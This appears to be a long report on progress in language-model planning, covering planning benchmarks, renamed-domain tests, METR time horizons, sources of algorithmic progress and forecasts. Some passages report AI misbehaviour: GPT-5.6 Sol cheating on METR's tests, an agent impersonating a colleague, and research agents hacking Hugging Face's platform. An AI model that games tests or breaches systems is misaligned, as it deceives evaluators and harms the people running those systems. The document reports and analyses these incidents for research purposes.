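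| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini was ahead in four of the eight domains and behind in the rest. Language models did especially well where plans repeat a pattern, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved only a third of the tasks in Sokoban, where a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

A long plan therefore doesn't always require looking far ahead. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for running a lift, but much of such a plan is picking people up and dropping them off. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This works when any valid plan counts, but it avoids the harder problem of finding a short one. Classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan. They also typically need only seconds on a single processor core and use far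 less energy than the language models.

### Disguised names

A model can guess from the name "drive" that an action moves a truck, without reading the rules. Corrêa and colleagues therefore made a second version of every task, replacing the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the rules. A model that still succeeds must either be using the rules too or have recognised the domain from its structure.

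Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, while weaker models lost more. GPT-5 fell from 205 tasks to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none.

In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) but never the other four. Yet with the disguise it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recalling similar puzzles therefore probably doesn't explain most of its success, although it could have learned a useful strategy for a domain without being able to name the domain.

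Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. So extra compute partly made up for the missing hints.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a larger effect in another Blocksworld experiment. They gradually renamed the terms that describe a state, a few at a time, and left the possible moves and the shortest solutions unchanged. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of tasks with ordinary names and for 40.0% with every term renamed. It always attempted a plan, but after the renaming more of its actions were badly written or impossible in the current state. The model seems to have lost track of the rules more than it failed to look ahead.

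### Transfer to new domains

All eight competition domains were public long before these models came out, and outsiders don't know which planning problems the models trained on. Researchers who want to measure transfer therefore train smaller models themselves and keep some domains out of the training data.

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 solved tasks from ten domains. The model solved 82.9% of new tasks in those domains but none of 500 tasks in two other domains. Its plans for the unfamiliar domains mostly obeyed the rules but looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

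Reinforcement learning with a program that checked the plans did not help with the unfamiliar domains, but it did make the model less dependent on the plans' formatting. When the researchers removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans, a model trained only by imitation solved 4% of Blocksworld tasks instead of 90%. A model that switched to reinforcement learning after one round of imitation solved 92% in the same stripped format. The study tested only one small model on two unfamiliar domains, and Belcamino and colleagues suggest that transfer may require many more training domains or a larger model.

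Changing how the rules are described can produce some transfer. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) trained a small network on seven of eight domains and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each domain. The network chooses actions without searching ahead. The researchers changed only the task description and kept the training examples, architecture and training procedure the same.

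| What the network receives | Success in training domains | Success in an unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| Names of actions and properties | 58.9% | 0% |
| The role that each plays in the rules | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| Roles, links between actions, and closeness to the goal | 58.3% | 22.6% |

The links directly represent that one action produces what another needs. For example, picking up a ball makes it possible to drop it, just as letting a passenger into a lift makes it possible to let them out. A network that learns this pattern in one domain can use it in the other. Choosing legal actions at random solved only 3.3% of the tasks in unfamiliar domains.

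This is strong evidence for the sceptics' claim that task representation matters. It also shows that tests on familiar domains can mislead, since the first and third versions did almost equally well there. But people designed the better description, and even with it, success in unfamiliar domains ranged from 4% to 68%. The lowest score was in Logistics, where the network can't distinguish loading a truck from loading a plane.

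Transfer may be easier if the model can leave the search to another program. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model that learns to manage a classical planner by choosing which of 21 helper agents should repair the problem description. When the researchers kept four of 11 domains out of training, the model's success rate in those four was within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate in the training domains. But training the model did not help on long problems that exceeded the planner's search budget.

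Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can also make a model worse at others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of four environments at a time (online shopping, Sokoban, household chores or a simulated science laboratory) and tested it on the other three. In their preliminary experiments, scores on the unseen environments fell as training continued.

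Similarity between tasks mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban transferred to the science laboratory better than training on household chores did, even though the chores involve manipulations similar to those in the laboratory. The best training environments tended to require difficult plans and give the model a lot of information to sort through. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, so the researchers tested the effect of extra information by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw, which consistently improved transfer.

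The quality of the training tasks matters too. *PlanningBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 300 planning tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on TravelPlanner, a separate benchmark, from 28.9% to 46.9%. Training on a similar number of tasks that professional annotators wrote from scratch raised it only to 33.9%.

One reason may be that the better tasks usually had a single best answer. On looser tasks, a model can earn partial credit without making the whole plan fit together. On three tests of following complicated instructions, the better tasks raised the average score from 38.7% to 45.8%, while generated tasks with less emphasis on a single best answer raised it only to 39.5%. Both used the same model and training method, so the result supports the view that a lack of good training experience limits planning. However, a travel plan is still a schedule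 that has to satisfy written constraints, so the skill transferred to a fairly similar kind of task.

### A private puzzle benchmark

Developers can train for a benchmark once its format is public. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), but Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public.

Guanghan Ning then tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

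Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on genre-specific data. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

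A smaller gain in points doesn't prove a smaller gain in ability, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. To use invented numbers, suppose a model's capability rises from 1 to 2. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, its score goes from 5% to 50%. On one with D = 1.5 and α = 1, it goes from 38% to 62%.

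The tie with Fable 5 is more informative, because Anthropic's Fable-class models scored only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. If Opus 5 was clearly ahead on the public games but tied on the private ones, part of its lead was probably specific to the public benchmark. We can't tell from Witness whether that part of the lead came from training on similar puzzles, and Witness is only one benchmark of one type of game.

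### Where long runs go wrong

Agents sometimes fail at long tasks for reasons other than bad planning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

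The researchers had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and record the earliest mistake that led to each failure. Most of the tasks were questions that required research.

| How the failure began | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Invented fact or result | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 11% |
| Poor coordination between agents | 8% |
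| Problem with a tool or interface | 7% |
| Faulty instructions | 4% |
| Problem in an external system | 1% |

Wrong decisions are the closest category to planning failures, although a decision can be wrong for other reasons. An agent that invents a fact may still plan sensibly based on it. But the share of planning failures could also be higher than 42%. In 56 of the 95 runs, returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would not have been enough to fix the problem, because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

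The typical mistake came 18% of the way through a run. If mistakes were rare and equally likely at every step, the typical one would come about halfway. The gap suggests early choices are riskier, though looking for the earliest mistake also lowers the figure.

In 68 runs, the agents' records contained evidence against a false belief before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. When agents made a new plan, they typically kept the false belief and changed only the next action. A better search through possible actions would not fix this, because the agent would still be planning from the false belief.

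Some failures had little to do with the agents. The researchers also searched one system's complete records and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 failed runs. In 25 of these, the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

The study's main weakness is that a language model classified the mistakes and no human checked its categories. In the runs where a human had also labeled the step at which the failure began, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The runs also come from older systems. The study includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents make the same mistakes and recover.

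Models also fail when they only have to write a plan in a single reply. On *PlanningBench*, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort met 92% of the individual requirements but got the whole plan right only 63% of the time. Across 11 models, 61% to 84% of failures were mainly errors in calculation, assignment or logic, and 5% to 11% were mainly from losing track of the developing plan. These errors are closer to planning failures than inventing a search result is, though some are just arithmetic mistakes.

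### What produced the gains?

Corrêa and colleagues gave every model the same kind of prompt and no tools, so a better harness can't explain the progress on the competition tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. On other benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-3, a harness can matter a great deal.

Corrêa and colleagues think the jump to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists two findings that fit this explanation. Reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Some gains therefore don't require more training compute. But reasoning models also use a lot of compute when they answer, so compute may still have mattered. The findings also don't separate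 the effect of the training method from the effect of the problems the models were trained on.

Researchers usually divide progress between compute and methods by comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. They attribute any reduction in compute to methods and the rest of the progress to more compute.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that better methods had contributed less to progress over the previous decade than increases in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers got much more out of the same compute than others, but growth in compute was the main reason for progress among the best models.

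Such estimates can count gains from compute as gains from methods. According to one estimate, methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They extrapolate that most of the total came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The Transformer's measured advantage grows as laboratories build larger models, even if its design stays the same.

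Better data makes it even harder to divide progress between compute and algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold saving. The essay guesses that hardware became 6 times as cheap, learning algorithms 5 times as efficient, engineering 2.5 times as efficient, and data 8 times as good (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600). If these guesses are right, data made the biggest difference, but a division into compute and algorithms would not show it.

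The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It estimates that the minimum training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. But this measures how little compute developers need to catch up with existing models. They can do so partly by training a small model on a stronger model's answers, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one.

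The table compares this with three other estimates. The last column gives the share of progress due to methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. The calculation assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a figure Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, for learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 16% |
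| Epoch AI, for compute needs that halve every eight months | 2.8-fold | 42% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2025 | 4-fold | 50% |
| MIRI, for catching up | 60-fold | 74% |

These estimates measure different things, so their average would mean little. The lowest estimate leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, which the essay describes as important but hard to express as efficiency.

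None of the estimates measures planning separately. They rely on next-word prediction, MMLU-Pro (a test of academic questions), or broad averages over many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues combine 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability and find faster gains in efficiency than earlier work did. They accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall capability predicted. In September 2026, Epoch AI similarly found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Planning, too, could have improved much faster or slower than the average. The estimates also count only training compute, not the compute a model uses to work through a plan.

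### A comparison that would separate the causes

Epoch AI argues that the wider debate about AI improving its own software rests on shaky data and needs experiments. For planning, the most useful publication would compare eight models from one laboratory, covering every combination of less or more pretraining, less or more reinforcement learning, and narrow or varied training tasks. Testing each model with two harnesses would give 16 results without extra training.

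The laboratory could choose the amounts so that two models used the same total compute, one with less pretraining and more reinforcement learning than the other. Any difference between them would then come from how the laboratory divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The test tasks would come from newly invented domains with disguised names, and a program would check the plans. Every model would have the same amount of compute for its answers.

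A cheaper version would test the copies of a model that laboratories save during a single training run. Comparing planning scores across successive copies would show how much reinforcement learning improved that model's planning, but not whether it would have improved a smaller model's planning as much.

Even the full comparison might not give each cause a fixed share of the improvement. Suppose more reinforcement learning raises a small model's success rate from 10% to 30% and a large model's from 20% to 80%. More pretraining then adds 10 percentage points with little reinforcement learning and 50 with a lot.

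## How soon and how suddenly strong planning could arrive

The three views predict different speeds of progress. If compute is the limit, planning should improve about as fast as companies can pay for chips, and slow down when their spending does. In the review of the biological anchors forecast, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, and better methods contributed a factor of 3.0. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months at that rate, it would double every 8.6 months if companies stopped adding chips and methods kept improving at the same pace. Each doubling would probably take longer than that, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

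If experience is the limit, strong planning should arrive in one field after another, starting where feedback is quick and easy to get. Suppose the longest programming tasks that models can complete are 100 times as long as the longest legal tasks. If both lengths double every four months, legal work is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years. Fields where nobody can grade the results might improve more slowly than that.

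If methods are the limit, progress could stall for years while extra chips add little, then jump when someone applies a new idea using compute that companies have already built. A method that needs a hundredth of the compute would match about 23 months of ordinary progress at 10.7-fold a year, and a company could gain all of it in a single training run.

### METR's time horizons

The usual evidence for how fast planning is improving comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

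A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work would take a person, and models usually finish much faster. A model can't reach that horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because nobody has to remember the first problem to solve the last.

The horizon is not a sharp limit either. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success evidently depends on what a task requires as well as its length.

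Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
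| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Models are reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizons. Their 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter, and models can rank differently at the two success rates. Opus 4.6 had almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. If Mythos Preview's curve kept its shape, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks.

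The error bars are wide because there are few long tasks. In January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

A METR researcher told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Lee (2026) also points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that longer tasks are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off from their jobs.

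Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

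Progress has surprised even some forecasters who expected it to be fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that by March her forecast already seemed much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result is at the upper end of what she expected.

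### From 16 hours to a month

The time to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target ÷ current horizon). Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. The table also shows the result for GPT-6 Astra, assuming a 40-hour horizon, and for Mythos Preview at 80% success.

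| Starting point | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, April 2026 | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the one-month horizon by nine months at the faster rate and by 16 months at the slower one. Even at 80% success, a one-month horizon would fall short of strong planning. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also compares models with people new to the project, who usually take longer than those who normally do the work. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people and seldom limit resources or penalize mistakes. A month-long plan in a real company usually has to deal with other people, limited resources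 and the consequences of mistakes.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI does much worse on ordinary work than on METR's benchmark. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' success rate on tasks of that length rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. These figures imply that the agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

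The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that extrapolating METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's. That is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months. Naam argues that the real delay will be longer, because task length has grown much more slowly inside OpenAI than on the benchmark. The comparison isn't exact, since researchers may give harder or vaguer tasks to better agents.

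Planning without written reasoning is improving far more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes when the models have to answer immediately. This time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, it would take nearly 12 years to reach tasks that take people a working month. The study used different tasks from METR's, but the result fits the finding that larger models gain only a few steps of latent planning. Anyone who forecasts strong planning within a few years therefore has to assume that models will keep writing their plans down.

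### Why the trend fits all three views

METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. All three views can explain the acceleration, because the wider use of reinforcement learning around 2024 changed the training objective, used more compute and gave models new experience at the same time.

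Part of the acceleration may come from how METR measures it. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because older models scored lower on the new set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

One essay from early 2026 argued, like Toby Ord, that the easy early gains from reinforcement learning would run out, and predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. This prediction could have helped to separate the views. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of such a slowdown yet, although a trend fitted over several years would be slow to reflect a recent change.

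Differences between tasks are more informative than the overall trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users.

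The experience view predicts this unevenness, at least for tasks that need judgment, where useful feedback is scarce. But coding usually gives quick feedback, so the 25% figure fits less well. Sceptics about current methods can also reply that good judgment needs a different training objective. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to create many graded examples of a judgment task and see whether ordinary training then worked.

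### The case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects strong planning to arrive suddenly. He thinks the human cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which has to be simple because its design fits in the genome. People with the same brain design developed farming, science and computers. He concludes that a far better learning method than today's must exist, and that researchers could find it while working on toy models.

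He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which leaves them no clear way to go far beyond existing human knowledge. His test of general ability, which is also a good example of strong planning, is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He argues that current models can do parts of this but need someone to keep intervening and assigning tasks.

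Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. In 2025, the world already had the equivalent of a few million much more powerful chips. If he is right, companies could run millions of copies soon after the discovery, each able to learn a new job the way a person does, and people could not have predicted this from trends in the performance of language models.

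Critics expect a more gradual change. One argument is that researchers would first build a weak version of the new method, probably combine it with language models, and improve it in steps that show up in existing trends. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with huge profit potential rarely come many years after they became possible, but he cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as examples.

Another critic points out that several alternatives to the Transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests most gains come from scale. But these designs all belong to the same general approach, so they may share a limit that a different approach would avoid. A third critic doubts that the brain's algorithm is simple enough for anyone to discover all at once.

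The falling cost of computation gives some support to Byrnes. One estimate from the debate is that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, when many more researchers could afford to test ideas at that scale. The person who made the estimate still thought that, without the progress of language models, this argument justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

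The same premises also allow for a long stall. One reader argued that if language models can't become general planners, there is little reason to expect a much better method in the next five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without finding it.

An earlier essay describes another way planning ability could jump, called a "planning overhang". At the time, language models were becoming good at making plans but had few goals of their own. If someone later built a goal-seeking agent, it could get plans from a language model and so plan well from the start. Instead, developers turned language models into agents and improved their planning and goal-seeking together, so no large overhang built up. A small one did appear on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply when only its harness was improved.

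Reasoning models did not bring a sudden jump either. METR's trend became steeper after they spread, but time horizons grew over a series of models instead of going straight from minutes to months. This is evidence for gradual change, but reasoning models built on language models, and Byrnes expects something that replaces language models.

### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that AI would take about 20 years to automate all work that people can do remotely. He gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

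Erdil puts the world's wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year, and calculates that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Very fast growth usually slows, though. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation, it doubled at most twice in the following 25 years. One reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, which may be a poor guide to how much work AI does.

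His main assumption about planning is that it will need a lot of compute. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. Erdil expects AI to become slower and more expensive as tasks get longer and involve more kinds of information. He therefore looks for the date at which the world's AI chips could perform more operations than all human brains together:

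- 8 billion brains × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 10²⁵ operations per second
- $10 trillion a year spent on chips in about 2045 ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second

The cost of agents at OpenAI fits part of this argument. iXBT reports that the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. But each researcher's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, so the money bought a lot of work. The calculation would also give a much earlier date if better methods let an AI do a person's work with far fewer operations than a brain uses. Erdil doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks finding such methods takes compute and real-world data as well as clever researchers.

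### McCluskey's forecast three years on

McCluskey predicted in 2023 that there would be a period when AI had mostly human-level abilities but was too short-sighted for a rogue AI to be a major problem. He hoped this period would last more than a year and that AI assistants would speed up safety research during it. He compared AI's planning at the time to a two-year-old's and its other reasoning to a nearly four-year-old's.

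He was right that planning would lag. Models that reason very well about a single problem still do worse as tasks get longer, and METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was only about three hours. OpenAI's researchers report that agents help them test ideas much faster, which partly fulfils his hope for useful assistants. But he expected robots to overtake language models by learning from their own actions. Instead, companies trained language models to act on computers, and the gap in planning is closing faster than his argument suggested.

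The claim about danger has held up less well. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests so often that METR couldn't measure it, and cheating on a test doesn't take a month-long plan. According to iXBT, AI research agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hacked its platform in July 2026. These incidents are far from the large-scale harm McCluskey had in mind, so they don't refute him, but they show that agents that can't plan far ahead can still cause trouble. His safe period would also end soon if the horizon reaches a month in 2027.

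### When AI does the research

All these forecasts change if AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

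If this is right, a shortage of good methods might not last long. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and the measure covers only tasks that are easy to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's staff told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from humans.

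Experiments could become the new limit on the speed of research. Suppose half of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half, programming and writing, ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming and writing took no time at all, research would be only twice as fast. To go further, a laboratory needs more compute or better choices about which experiments to run.

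*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can make those choices. Its eight unpublished research tasks include selecting data for pretraining and making a model resist attacks. The AI being tested designs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code, so the test measures judgment rather than programming skill. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall.

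Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding agent and the same budget. They compared the model with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. In the example above, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the waiting time from 0.5 to 0.22 and make the whole project about 3.7 times as fast.

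The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the newer rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. The models are getting much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. This slower trend is a reason for caution if strong planning needs a method that no expert has found yet.

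The tasks also have quick feedback and clear scores, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. Choosing experiments one after another is a form of planning, but a researcher who chooses a direction for the next two years gets much less help from the results. The results of an older METR test were less impressive. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR estimated that AI was better value than human researchers only for budgets of up to $3,300.

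### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it defines as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

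Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder depends heavily on how much planning the job requires. He had assumed it would need an 80% horizon of three years, and cut this to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. That model had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it would take 10.7 doublings, which at four months each would last until September 2029. His median is more than a year earlier, so he must expect the doublings to speed up.

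In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which doesn't require choosing a horizon. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. This method assumes that no special difficulty with long plans will stop the trend near the end. One member of the group thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

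The forecasts in the table are for different achievements, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Date | What it assumes about planning |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | An 80% horizon of one year is enough, and doublings get faster |
| Lifland: Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Progress is slower, with a current doubling time of 4.5 months |
| Lee: month-long programming tasks | 2028 | The horizon keeps doubling every six or seven months |
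| Jaffe and Sherburn: superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's model | Late 2028, instead of mid-2030 | Skill at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months and carries over to real research |
| Erdil: all remote work | About 2045 | Long, varied tasks need roughly as much compute as human brains use |

Some people expect even faster progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, after METR's report on Anthropic, that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that AI's success at some kinds of research will extend to the kinds it does badly, including choosing which problems to work on. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

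AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A law or agreement that slowed development would push those dates back, even if the group is right about planning.
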